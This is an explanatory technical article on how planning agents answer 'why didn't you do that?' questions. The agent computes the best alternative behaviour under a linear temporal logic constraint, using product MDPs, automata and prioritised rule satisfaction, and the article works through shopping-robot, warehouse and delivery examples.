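# Answering "Why didn't you do that?": Explaining an agent's plan by its best alternative under a temporal constraint

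## What a why-not question asks, and the formal tools for answering it

When an agent such as a robot or a planning program does something unexpected, its user often asks why it did not do something else. One way to answer is for the agent to treat the alternative as a constraint on its behaviour. It works out the best it could have done under that constraint, then explains its actual choice by comparing the two. This is a form of contrastive explanation, an idea from philosophy and psychology. The formal tools come from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that computes sequences of actions towards a goal.

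Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz (2020), in *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions*, built a small system of this kind around a simulated shopping robot. The shop sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot has instructions to leave with as many items as it can and, with higher priority, not to leave with anything it has not bought. It has only enough money for one item, so it buys the glasses and leaves. The user asks, "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" The robot replies that it could have, but that doing so would have violated more important rules. If the user asks how it would have done it, the robot describes picking up both items, buying the watch and leaving. If the user asks which rule that breaks, the robot replies that it would have left with the glasses without buying them.

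In the alternative, the robot steals one item and pays for the other, although it could have stolen both. The system compares the robot's behaviour with the least bad way of doing what the user asked about, so it cannot make that behaviour look better by choosing a needlessly bad alternative.

### Facts and foils

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists know about how people explain things to each other. His first finding is that people rarely want the causes of an event as such. They ask why P happened rather than some Q they expected, even when they leave Q unsaid. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). In the shop, the fact is that the robot left with only the glasses, and the foil is leaving with both items.

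The standard illustration is a story about the American bank robber Willie Sutton, which Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) retell from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Asked why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied that the money was there, though he denied saying so in his memoirs. The reply explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but it doesn't explain why he robbed banks rather than not robbing them, which is presumably what the questioner wanted to know.

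A cause can therefore explain a fact against one foil and fail against another. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the lack of food reserves may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton proposes that a contrastive explanation must cite something that made the difference between fact and foil. A consideration that counts equally for both cannot explain the choice between them. The robot did have instructions to bring things home, but citing them would not answer the user's question, since leaving with both items would have served those instructions even better.

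Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. Miller reports Lipton's argument that they require only the difference between the two cases, whereas a question with no foil calls for all the causes. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who dispute that every why-question has an implicit foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, to see how it fits into the world, and turn to contrasts when something surprises them. The dispute matters little here, because a user who asks "Why didn't you do that?" has been surprised and has named at least part of the foil.

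To find out what people ask about plans, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 participants plans from three planning scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 5 "how" and 6 "what". They classed 151 of the 168 as contrastive questions about specific decisions in the plan. The sample is small, and the count depends on the researchers' own coding. In the largest category, with 75 questions, the user asks why an action is in the plan "rather than not being used", so the foil is the negation of the fact.

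Bare negation is difficult to explain against because it does not identify a single alternative, or foil. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The negation, that Elizabeth did not open it, covers her leaving it closed, her opening the window instead, and Michael opening the door for her. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. The method resolves this by having the agent consider all the behaviours that have the property the user asked about and select the one that best serves its own objective. This optimal foil is a single behaviour, so the agent can compare it with what it did.

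The optimal foil may still not be the alternative the user had in mind. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess an unstated foil. They gave 200 participants short scenes, such as Sally opening a window in a hot room, and had separate groups judge what the questioner meant, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to the event, and what could have happened instead. Judgements of what could have happened instead tracked the chosen foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. This mildly supports using the optimal foil, since it is something the agent could have done, but the study did not test whether people favour the alternative that is best for the agent. The results also suggest that language models cannot be relied on to guess the foil as people do. Four models were given the same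 scenes, and even in GPT-5.2 the "could have happened instead" judgements accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in foil choice, against 67 per cent in people.

### Three readings of "Why not B?"

Even with the foil settled, "Why didn't you do B?" can ask for different things.

The user may want to know how much worse B would have been. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) gives an example from a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program adds penalty points whenever a schedule breaks a policy: 3 points for overriding a nurse's preference, and 5 points plus the shortfall for understaffing a shift. A night shift that needs three nurses and gets one adds 5 + 2 = 7 points. The program explains a decision by the penalties that a different decision would have added. Users can understand this explanation if they know what the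 penalties stand for.

Or the user may want to know what made B impossible. When asked why it did not buy everything, the shopping robot replies that buying everything was impossible. The reply is correct, but most people would want to know that the robot did not have enough money. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm detects when no behaviour has the queried property but does not look for the feature of the environment responsible.

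Finally, the user may want to know what would have to be different for the agent to choose B on its own. For example, the robot would have bought both items if it had had enough money. This question is about changes in the agent's circumstances or objective, whereas the question about cost keeps those fixed and changes only the behaviour. Lipton's discussion suggests why this question is harder. Answering it means reasoning backwards from a different outcome to an earlier difference that would have produced it, and there are usually many candidates. If the winner of a race had not won, it might have been because he had trained less, fallen or faced a stronger field.

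The method directly answers the question of how much worse the alternative would have been. It keeps the starting situation, the workings of the environment and the agent's objective fixed, adds only the property the user asked about as a constraint, and computes the best plan that satisfies it. If no plan does, the computation shows this, but explaining why takes further work. Questions about changed circumstances require other techniques, such as causal models and methods that compare the user's model of the task with the agent's.

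An answer about cost is, strictly, a justification, Miller's term for an account of why a decision is good. Such an account need not describe how the system reached the decision. If an agent chooses by optimising a known objective, the justification also largely explains the choice, because the agent chose its behaviour for being better than the foil. If an agent's behaviour comes from training, the same comparison can show that the behaviour was better than the foil, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent behaved that way for that reason.

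### Decision processes, policies and value

To compute a foil, the agent needs a model of what its actions do, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, an initial state s₀ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the shop, for example, if the robot takes the action *pickUp* while the object is on the shelf, then with probability 1 it is holding the object in the next state.

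A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, such as "if you are holding something unpaid that you can afford, buy it". Some policies depend only on the current state, and others on the whole history. An agent needs the history when its instructions concern past events that the state does not record. For example, a robot told to inspect two rooms before reporting back must remember which rooms it has inspected.

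Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions such as "object on shelf, *leaveStore*, outside". In a deterministic MDP, where every transition probability is 0 or 1, a policy that makes no random choices yields exactly one trajectory from the initial state. The explanation algorithm of Kasenberg and colleagues requires this because it compares the actual trajectory with one alternative. When chance plays a part, an explanation has to compare policies by what they achieve on average.

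The value of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted:

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … ], starting from s₀ = s and choosing actions by π.

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives with the third action adds 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 to the value. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. For an agent that pursues rewards, a foil is worse than the agent's own policy by the amount of value the agent would lose by adopting it.

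### Temporal logic

Users ask about properties of a whole course of events, such as "leave while holding everything" or "don't buy anything". These are clumsy to write as rewards, but linear temporal logic (LTL) is designed to express them. Its basic statements are atomic propositions, such as *holding* or *leftStore*, which are each true or false in a given state. The usual connectives combine them (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or"), and four operators specify when they hold.

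| Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X φ ("next") | φ is true at the next step | X *holding*: one step from now, the robot is holding the object |
| F φ ("eventually") | φ is true now or at some later step | F *leftStore*: sooner or later, the robot is outside |
| G φ ("always") | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬*bought*: the robot never buys the object |
| φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") | φ₂ becomes true at some point, and φ₁ is true at every step before it | *onShelf* U *holding*: the object stays on the shelf until the robot has it in hand |

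Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, and a variant called LTLf describes finite ones. An agent's trajectory is finite, so it helps to know when a finite sequence already determines whether its infinite continuations satisfy a formula. A finite sequence is a bad prefix for φ if every infinite continuation of it violates φ, and a good prefix if every infinite continuation satisfies φ.

A formula is **safe** if every infinite sequence that violates it has a bad prefix. "Never leave with unpaid goods" is safe because once the robot has done so, nothing later can repair the violation. A formula is **co-safe** if every infinite sequence that satisfies it has a good prefix. "Eventually leave with the object" is co-safe because once the robot has done so, the formula is satisfied whatever happens next. (Kasenberg and colleagues swap these two definitions, but their algorithm uses good and bad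 prefixes as described here.) Negating a safe formula gives a co-safe one and vice versa, which is useful for turning a question about what the agent did into a constraint on what it might have done instead.

Some formulas are neither. One is GF φ, "φ happens infinitely often", because after any finite stretch φ may still recur forever or never happen again. Kasenberg and colleagues exclude such formulas and consider this a small loss because their trajectories are finite. The restriction allows a simple finite-state machine to track each remaining formula as the agent acts.

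### ShopWorld

The simplest version of the shopping example, which Kasenberg and colleagues call ShopWorld, has one object for sale. The robot can only pick the object up, put it down, buy it or leave the store. Five propositions describe each state: *holding*, *bought*, *canAfford*, *onShelf* and *leftStore*. The environment is deterministic, and a trajectory ends when the robot leaves.

In place of a reward function the robot has two formulas to satisfy:

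- the goal, F(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*), to leave the store with the object;
- the rule, G¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding* ∧ ¬*bought*), never to be outside with an object it has not bought.

The goal is co-safe and the rule is safe. The rule also has higher priority, which means the robot will give up any number of lower-priority goals rather than break it. When formulas have equal priority, numerical weights determine how the robot trades them off against each other.

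If the robot starts with enough money, it picks up the object, buys it and leaves. The trajectory has four states, and in the last of them *holding*, *bought* and *leftStore* are all true, so the robot has met its goal and kept its rule. If it starts without enough money, it performs only one action, *leaveStore*, which keeps the rule but fails the goal. Under the two formulas alone, leaving immediately would rank no higher than picking the object up, putting it back and then leaving. Kasenberg and colleagues note that adding a small penalty per step, with the lowest priority, makes the agent take the shortest route.

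## Turning the user's question into a temporal constraint

The shopping robot plans with formulas, but its user asks questions in English. Before the robot can compute an alternative, the question must be translated into a queried property φ, the formula that the alternative must satisfy. A mistranslation is easy to miss because the robot will find the best behaviour for whatever formula it receives.

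### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues collected questions from 15 participants with no background in planning. The participants watched animations of three plans: a family crossing a river by boat, trucks and aeroplanes delivering six packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. They wrote down each question with the moment that prompted it, and watched again until they had no more questions.

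The researchers then split each question into a fact and a contrast case. One participant asked why the son had swapped places with the fisherman, and added that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. Because the participant named the action they expected, the researchers categorized the question as asking why one action was taken in place of another.

The 151 contrastive questions fell into seven types. The other 17 were "how" and "what" questions or had nothing to do with planning, such as "Why did the pink square change to green?"

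The table below gives an LTL formula for what the user expected in each type of question. The formulas are translations of the questions, not Krarup and colleagues' notation, because they build their constraints directly into the planning model. The proposition *a* is true at the step where the agent performs action A, *b* is true at the step where it performs action B, *s* is true in state S, and *w* is true only at the times the user would allow. The arrow in x → y means "if x, then y".

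| What the user asks | Questions | Queried property φ |
|---|---|---|
| Why is A in the plan, rather than not? | 75 | G ¬*a* |
| Why does the agent do A in state S, rather than B? | 35 | F(*s* ∧ *b*) |
| Why is A not in the plan, rather than in it? | 17 | F *a* |
| Why does A not come before B, rather than coming before it? | 10 | ¬*b* U (*a* ∧ F *b*) |
| Why is A outside a time window, rather than only inside it? | 6 | G(*a* → *w*) |
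| Why is A at time T, rather than at least so much earlier or later? | 6 | F *a* ∧ G(*a* → *w*) |
| Why is A not in a time window, rather than in it? | 2 | F(*a* ∧ *w*) |

The first four types concern only which events happen and in what order. They account for 137 of the 151 questions, and all four formulas are safe or co-safe.

The remaining 14 questions mention clock time. LTL counts steps, and a step may last a second or an hour, so "between minute 11 and minute 13" can be expressed in LTL only if the model includes a proposition like *w*. Krarup and colleagues add a fact to the model that becomes true when the window opens and false when it closes. The alternative is to use a richer language such as metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators, so F with the subscript [11, 13] means "at some time between 11 and 13".

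Some questions fit neither solution. A user who asks "Why did it take so long to accomplish A?" does not say how long would be acceptable. Krarup and colleagues suggest that such a user can add constraints one at a time, forcing the relevant events closer together until the result looks right. They concede that the user would have to work out which constraints to add, and in what order.

The counts also depend on how the researchers coded questions that named no alternative. They took the negation of the fact as the contrast case. Some of the 75 questions about why an action was in the plan may therefore have come from participants who had a particular alternative in mind. For those questions, G ¬*a* is weaker than what the participant meant.

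### Formulas weaker than the question

A warehouse example from Krarup and colleagues shows the effect of a weak formula. Two robots, Tom and Jerry, must deliver two pallets, and a robot must set up a shelf before either can put a pallet on it. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Jerry delivers pallet 1 and then pallet 2.

The user asks why Jerry unloads pallet 1 before pallet 2, rather than after. The system adds a constraint that Jerry may unload pallet 1 only after unloading pallet 2. In the new plan, which takes 27.5 minutes, Tom delivers pallet 1 and Jerry never unloads it. This plan satisfies the constraint but doesn't show the user what would happen if Jerry made both deliveries in the opposite order. The formula in the table would have prevented this by requiring both actions. Krarup and colleagues instead have the user add further constraints that require both actions.

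The same thing happens with time windows. If Jerry may unload pallet 2 only between minutes 11 and 13, the planner again assigns the job to Tom, and the plan takes 23.5 minutes, 3.5 minutes longer than the original. This plan satisfies G(*a* → *w*) because Jerry never performs the action. If the user instead requires Jerry to unload the pallet within the window, written F(*a* ∧ *w*), no plan exists.

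An "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, which logicians call vacuous truth. This is a particular problem here because the planner looks for the best behaviour that satisfies φ. If avoiding the action is better under the planner's objective than performing it as the user wanted, the optimal foil will leave it out.

Requiring an action to happen causes the opposite problem. When the user asks why Tom does not set up shelf 4, the new plan sends Tom there to set it up, then carries on much as before and finishes three minutes later. The action satisfies F *a* but serves no purpose. Krarup and colleagues think users will normally want their suggestion to contribute to the goal, though they point out that a user may instead want to know whether the plan has room for extra work that the goal does not mention.

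The timing of the suggestion can matter just as much. "Why didn't Tom load pallet 2?" could mean "why not at the moment he set up shelf 6?" or "why not at some point in the plan?" On the first reading, the system keeps the plan fixed up to that moment and then substitutes the new action. The robots get stuck, because both are holding pallets, no shelf is ready, and a robot cannot set up a shelf while it holds a pallet. On the second reading, φ requires only that Tom load pallet 2 at some point, and there is a plan that takes 23.5 minutes.

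### Checking the premise

Kasenberg and colleagues let users ask about any property that a safe or co-safe formula can express, rather than choose from a list of question types. Users can ask "ψ?" to find out whether ψ is true of what the agent did, or "Why ψ?" to have the agent justify it. Since ψ in "Why ψ?" describes what happened, the queried property φ is its negation. "Why didn't you leave the store with the object?" becomes "Why G¬(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*)?", and φ is F(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*).

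A user who asks a why-question assumes that the fact is true, but may be wrong about what the agent did. The system therefore first checks ψ against the agent's actual trajectory. If ψ is false, the system corrects the user and computes no foil. It supports the correction with the smallest set of time-stamped facts that proves ψ false. To refute "you never bought anything", it needs only the fact that the robot had bought the glasses at step 2. To refute "you left while the object was still on the shelf", it needs a fact for every step, for example that the robot was still inside at step 0 and that the object was off the shelf at steps 1, 2 and 3.

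The check also reveals an easy mistake to make when translating quantifiers, words such as "anything" and "everything". Kasenberg and colleagues extend LTL with ∀x ("for every object x") and ∃x ("for some object x"). As before, the robot could afford only one item and bought the glasses.

- "Why didn't you buy anything?" becomes "Why ∀x G¬*bought*(x)?" The question assumes that, for every item, the robot never bought it. This is false, and the robot replies, "I bought the glasses."
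- "Why didn't you buy everything?" becomes "Why ∃x G¬*bought*(x)?" The question assumes that there is some item the robot never bought. This is true of the watch, so the system looks for a way to buy every item, finds none, and replies that it was impossible.

The user says "everything", but the formula for the fact contains "some", because negating "every" gives "some ... not". A translator that copies "everything" directly into the formula will produce the wrong formula.

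The order of quantifiers and temporal operators matters too. "Hold everything" could mean that the robot holds each item at some time, ∀x F *holding*(x), or that it holds all of them at once, F ∀x *holding*(x). A robot that picks up the glasses, puts them down and then picks up the watch satisfies only the first, weaker formula.

Questions that name both what the agent did and what the user expected instead need a more careful premise check. In "Why did you buy the glasses rather than the watch?", the expected behaviour is to buy the watch and never the glasses: F *bought*(watch) ∧ G¬*bought*(glasses). The negation of this formula is true of the robot in the example, but it would also be true of a robot that had bought both items or neither. The user's premise would be false in those cases, so the system has to check separately that the robot bought the glasses and that it did not buy the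 watch.

This φ also falls outside the permitted class, since joining a safe formula to a co-safe one can give a formula that is neither. Krarup and colleagues criticised an earlier version of the system for recognising only "Why A?" and not "Why A rather than B?", and because of this restriction their objection still partly applies to the later query language. An obvious fix is to treat the two halves as separate constraints, each safe or co-safe by itself.

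### Task sequences and standing preferences

Other systems balance what users can express against ease of use differently. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, explain behaviour that teams of agents have learned by trial and error. The number of joint states and actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so spelling them out would be tedious at best for a user. Instead, the user lists tasks in order and says which agents should complete each one.

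In one example, three robots have to put out a fire, clear an obstacle and rescue a victim. The user asks why robots I and II do not clear the obstacle first, after which robot II would fight the fire alone. The formula follows a fixed template, F(τ₁ ∧ F(τ₂ ∧ …)), where τ₁ is the first task and its agents, τ₂ is the second, and so on. Here τ₁ is robots I and II clearing the obstacle, and τ₂ is robot II fighting the fire. The user does not mention the victim, so the robots may perform the rescue at any point.

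Because every task on the list has to happen, no behaviour can satisfy the template vacuously. This also means that users cannot ask for something *not* to happen, which was the most common request in Krarup and colleagues' study. The system uses the formula to check whether the trained team has a nonzero probability of completing the tasks in that order, not to measure how much worse the best such behaviour would be.

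*Generating Explainable Counterfactual Policies through Temporal Logic Queries*, by Lequen, Legrand-Lixon and Saulières, treats the formula as a preference that the agent should take into account. The user asks "What if?" more than "Why not?" In a grid world with cliffs, the user might want the agent to collect a treasure at some point (F *treasure*), to stay away from cliff edges (G *safe*), or to step away immediately whenever it comes near one (G(¬*safe* → X *safe*)). In a restaurant, the user might want the waiter never to leave both tables dirty at the same time. The user can combine several formulas if each is safe or co-safe, so the method can handle the two-part question about the glasses and the watch. It searches for policies that satisfy the formulas and stay as close as possible to the agent's own. A premise check is less necessary here, because an agent that already satisfies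 the preference does not need to change.

The restriction to safe and co-safe formulas excludes one very natural request, G(x → F y): whenever x happens, y follows sooner or later. In the restaurant, x could be "the table is dirty" and y "the table is clean". No finite stretch of behaviour settles the matter, because the waiter may yet clean a dirty table and a clean one may become dirty again. Lequen and colleagues propose approximating the request with a deadline:

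G(x → (y ∨ X y ∨ XX y ∨ … ∨ Xⁿ y))

Now y has to follow within n steps of x, and once n steps have passed without it, nothing later can repair the violation.

The new formula is stricter than the old one because it excludes behaviours that satisfy the user's request but miss the deadline. The best behaviour under the deadline may therefore serve the agent's objective less well than the best behaviour the user would have accepted. Users seldom specify n, and if it is too small, the explanation exaggerates how much worse the agent would do by following the request.

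Lequen and colleagues define X y as false at the end of a finite sequence, because there is no next step. A run that ends just as a table becomes dirty would then break the rule, even though the waiter still had time to clean it. A weaker "next" operator, which is true at the final step, avoids this problem.

The word "always" is ambiguous. A user who says "always stay away from the cliff" may mean a strict rule that a single lapse breaks permanently, or may want the agent to stay away as much as possible. G *safe* expresses the strict rule. Lequen and colleagues' system deducts a point the first time the agent breaks such a rule and nothing afterwards. Suppose the treasure lies beside a cliff. An agent that fetches it will lose the point anyway, so this preference gives it no further reason to avoid the edge on the way to its goal. If the user meant "as much as possible", every extra step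 beside the cliff should count against the agent. Lequen and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and plan to build the distinction into their language.

Kasenberg and colleagues already allow a form of counting in the robot's own rules, though not in users' questions. They count objects instead of steps, so the robot's rule against shoplifting penalises each stolen item separately.

### Who writes the formula

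Few users can write LTL, so most systems provide an interface that produces the formula for them. The simplest is a menu. In Krarup and colleagues' interface, the user picks one of the seven question types and fills in the blanks with actions from the planning model. Every question then has a definite meaning, but the user must know the model's names for actions and objects.

Users can apply one constraint on top of another, so the menu is less restrictive than it looks. Krarup and colleagues observe that for any valid plan, some sequence of constraints excludes every other plan, since the user can replace the actions one by one. This is possible in principle, but the user would already have to know the whole plan.

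*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that finds video clips of a trained agent matching a user's description, such as a car changing lanes or the frog in the arcade game Frogger crossing a road. In pilot studies, participants first described behaviour in their own words. Many descriptions were too ambiguous to formalise, such as "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log" and "The Frog can jump longer". Participants were then taught a template with a start state, an end state and forbidden actions, which produced clearer queries. The final version replaced typing with drop-down menus to reduce effort and errors.

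The template had a logical flaw that made its formulas too weak. It translated "The frog crosses the river without turning back" roughly as *start* → (¬*down* U *end*), which is true of every clip that begins outside the start state, whatever the frog does. The final interface fixes this by joining its conditions with "and".

A user of that interface chooses a start state, an end state and a condition c that either stays the same or changes along the way. If the user chooses "stays constant", the system builds

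(*start* ∧ c) ∧ X(c U *end*)

so that c remains true until the end state. With "changes", it builds

(*start* ∧ c) ∧ F ¬c ∧ FG *end*

On a finite clip, FG *end* means that the end condition is true in the last frame. So a user can ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, at some point has no car ahead of it, and finishes in lane 4.

These few menus allow 30,000 queries for the driving simulation and almost 11 billion for Frogger. The vocabulary limits users more, because a domain expert decides in advance which propositions appear in the menus and programs each one, for example by defining "lane 1" as a range of vertical positions on the screen. Amitai and colleagues also search only recordings of what the agent has done, so their menus could supply φ for a why-not question, but a planner would still have to compute the foil.

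Kasenberg and colleagues' system accepts questions in typed English. Its parser uses a combinatory categorial grammar, which assigns each word a category that determines how it combines with its neighbours and what it contributes to the sentence's meaning. The parser builds the formula as it works out the sentence's structure. This makes the translation predictable, but the parser covers only part of the query language, and someone has to extend the grammar to handle new kinds of question.

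Machine-learned translation could cover a wider range of questions. Lequen and colleagues suggest that it could open their method to non-specialists, and cite NL2LTL, a software package by Fuggitti and Chakraborti (2023) that converts English instructions into LTL. A language model can also translate questions without a purpose-built grammar. It can return a formula even for "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log", but that formula will set the delay to a specific number of steps, which the user never gave. High average accuracy would not reassure a user with one question, who needs to know whether this particular formula is right.

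In Kasenberg and colleagues' table of sample dialogues, the formula beside "Why didn't you leave the store while holding everything?" has ∀x where the robot's reply requires ∃x. This is probably a misprint, but if a translator made the same mistake, the formula would stand for "Why didn't you leave the store while holding *anything*?" The robot did leave with the glasses, so the premise check would fail and the robot would say so. The reply would be true but would not answer the question, and an attentive user would probably notice.

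Suppose the robot had no money and left with nothing. Both versions of the question have a true premise, so the check passes. The correct formula produces a foil in which the robot steals both items, and the mistranslated one produces a foil in which it steals one. The robot can truthfully answer either question by saying that it could have done so, but only by violating more important rules. This answer sounds sensible, so the user has no reason to suspect that the robot compared its behaviour with the wrong alternative, which breaks the rule against shoplifting once instead of twice. The user would discover the mistake if they asked how the robot would have done it, or if the system first restated the formula in plain words: "You are asking why I didn't leave with at least one item."

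## Computing the best behaviour that satisfies the constraint

Once the user's question has been translated into a formula φ, the agent has to find the behaviour that best serves its own objective among all those that satisfy φ. Ordinary planning methods for MDPs cannot do this directly, because they choose actions based only on the current state, and whether a behaviour satisfies φ usually depends on the history as well. For example, a delivery robot at its depot is in the same state whether or not it went to the pharmacy first, even if the user's question is about that visit.

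The agent therefore adds the relevant history to the state. It builds a small automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying φ, attaches this automaton to its model of the environment, and plans in the combined model with φ as the most important objective.

### From formula to automaton

A finite automaton has a set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ and some accepting states. It reads a trajectory one step at a time. When the agent is in state s, the automaton reads L(s), the set of propositions true in s, and moves from its current state q to δ(q, L(s)).

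For a co-safe formula, the automaton enters an accepting state as soon as the trajectory so far is a good prefix. For a safe formula, it enters an accepting state as soon as the trajectory so far is a bad prefix, so an accepting state means that the formula has already been violated.

Each of the two formulas in ShopWorld needs an automaton with only two states. The automaton for the goal starts in "not yet met" and moves permanently to "met" when *leftStore* and *holding* are both true. The automaton for the rule starts in "unbroken" and moves permanently to "broken" when the robot is outside with an object it has not bought.

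A constraint on order needs a few more. "Pharmacy before depot" can be written ¬*depot* U (*pharmacy* ∧ F *depot*), and its automaton has four states:

- the robot has visited neither place;
- it has visited the pharmacy but not yet the depot;
- it has visited the pharmacy and then the depot, which is the accepting state;
- it has visited the depot first, after which the automaton can never accept.

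If two histories lead to the same automaton state, the same continuations satisfy the formula after either one. The automaton state is therefore all the agent needs to remember about the past to track the formula.

### The product MDP

The agent now combines the automata with its MDP. If it has n formulas, a state of the product MDP is a list (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of the automaton for formula i. The actions stay the same, and the transition probabilities are

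P⊗((s, q₁, …, qₙ), a, (s′, q₁′, …, qₙ′)) = P(s, a, s′) if qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s′)) for every i, and 0 otherwise.

The environment behaves as before, and each automaton changes state according to what has just become true. Every trajectory of the original MDP corresponds to one trajectory of the product, whose final state shows which formulas the agent has satisfied or violated.

The automata record the relevant history in the product state, so a policy that depends only on the current product state is equivalent to a policy with memory in the original MDP. When the delivery robot is at its depot, its product state depends on whether it has already visited the pharmacy, so a planner can assign different values to the two cases.

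### Satisfaction vectors, priorities and weights

Kasenberg and colleagues score each formula by the state its automaton has reached. A co-safe formula scores 1 if the agent has satisfied it, a safe formula scores −1 if the agent has violated it, and either scores 0 otherwise. The scores for all the agent's formulas form a satisfaction vector. In ShopWorld, with the goal listed before the rule, a robot that buys the object and leaves with it scores (1, 0).

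To plan for these scores, the agent needs a reward for each step, so it uses the change in the satisfaction vector from one product state to the next. The changes along a trajectory add up to the final vector minus the initial vector. Since the agent cannot influence the initial vector, maximising total reward is the same as maximising the final score. Value iteration, a standard method, can then find the best policy by repeatedly updating each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it, until the values converge.

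Since the scores are vectors, the agent also needs a way of ranking them. Each formula i has a priority zᵢ and a weight wᵢ. To compare vectors v and v′, the agent computes a weighted difference for each priority level k:

Dₖ = the sum of wᵢ(vᵢ − vᵢ′) over all formulas i with priority k.

It then finds the highest level at which Dₖ is not zero. The agent prefers v if Dₖ is positive at that level and v′ if it is negative.

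Weights determine trade-offs within a priority level. If φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ have equal priority and the agent can satisfy either φ₁ alone or both φ₂ and φ₃, it chooses φ₁ only if w₁ is greater than w₂ + w₃.

Weights alone can produce the same ranking if each formula has a greater weight than all the less important ones combined. Kasenberg and colleagues consider priorities less cumbersome. In the shop with several items, each item has its own copy of the goal, so whoever sets the weights would have to know in advance how many items there are.

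### Adding the user's constraint

With this machinery, finding the optimal foil takes four steps:

1. Build an automaton for each of the agent's formulas and one for φ.
2. Combine them all with the MDP.
3. Give φ a weight of 1 and a priority one level above the agent's highest.
4. Solve the resulting planning problem, and follow the policy from the initial state to obtain the foil.

Because φ has a priority level to itself, any behaviour that satisfies it ranks above any behaviour that does not. Among the behaviours that satisfy φ, the agent's usual priorities and weights decide. If Φ is the set of the agent's own formulas, the foil is

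τ′ = argmax Sat(Φ, τ) over all trajectories τ that satisfy φ,

where "max" refers to the preference ranking. Kasenberg and colleagues print this equation with "min", which, read literally, would select the worst alternative. Their text describes the result as the alternative that best satisfies the agent's formulas, and their conference slides likewise describe a trajectory that "maximally satisfies" them. The planning problem that they go on to solve is also a maximisation.

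Before looking for the foil, the system plans with φ as its only formula to find out whether any behaviour satisfies it. This run is not strictly necessary, because φ has the highest priority in the main planning problem. If the solution to that problem violates φ, no behaviour can satisfy it.

### ShopWorld without money

Suppose the robot enters the store with no money and leaves immediately. The user asks, "Why didn't you leave the store with the object?" The queried property φ is F(*leftStore* ∧ *holding*), which is also the robot's goal.

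The planner now has to satisfy φ whatever the consequences. The robot cannot buy the object, so it can satisfy φ only by stealing it. If there is a small penalty per step, the foil is the shortest theft, which is *pickUp* followed by *leaveStore*.

| Behaviour | Action | Result | Goal | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | *leaveStore* | outside, empty-handed | 0 | 0 |
| Foil | *pickUp* | inside, holding the unpaid object | 0 | 0 |
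| Foil | *leaveStore* | outside, holding the unpaid object | 1 | −1 |

The fact scores (0, 0) and the foil scores (1, −1), so the foil is better on the goal but worse on the rule. The rule has higher priority, so the agent compares the rule scores first. Since 0 is greater than −1, it prefers the fact without comparing the goal scores.

The priorities determine the outcome here. If the goal and the rule had equal priority and equal weights, the differences would cancel out and the robot would be indifferent between stealing and leaving with nothing. If the goal instead had twice the rule's weight, the robot would have stolen the object in the first place.

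### A route with costs

The same method applies to the many agents that pursue a numerical objective such as low cost. For example, a delivery robot has to reach its depot, where its trip ends. The direct road costs 4, the road to the pharmacy costs 3, and the road from there to the depot costs 5. The robot drives straight to the depot, and the user asks, "Why didn't you go to the pharmacy first?"

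The map is small enough to solve by backward induction, which works back from the end of the trip. Without the constraint, the remaining cost is 0 at the depot and 5 at the pharmacy. From the start, the robot can drive directly to the depot at a cost of 4 or go through the pharmacy at a cost of 3 + 5 = 8, so the lowest cost is 4.

With the constraint, the planner works with product states:

- At the depot, having visited the pharmacy, the remaining cost is 0.
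- At the depot, without having visited the pharmacy, the cost is infinite, because the trip is over and the robot can no longer satisfy φ.
- At the pharmacy, the remaining cost is 5 + 0 = 5.
- At the start, the direct road costs 4 + ∞ and the road to the pharmacy costs 3 + 5, so the lowest cost is 8.

The infinite cost serves the same purpose as the top priority in ShopWorld, since no reduction in driving cost can make up for violating φ. The optimal foil drives to the depot via the pharmacy, and satisfying the user's request raises the cost from 4 to 8.

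### Why the foil should be optimal

The planner searches for the best behaviour that satisfies φ because only the best one supports a conclusion about all the others that satisfy it. Stopping at the first such behaviour would often be much quicker.

Write J(π) for the value that the agent's objective gives to policy π. Let π* be the agent's own policy and π_φ the best policy that satisfies φ. If π is any other policy that satisfies φ, then J(π) ≤ J(π_φ), and therefore

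J(π*) − J(π) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_φ).

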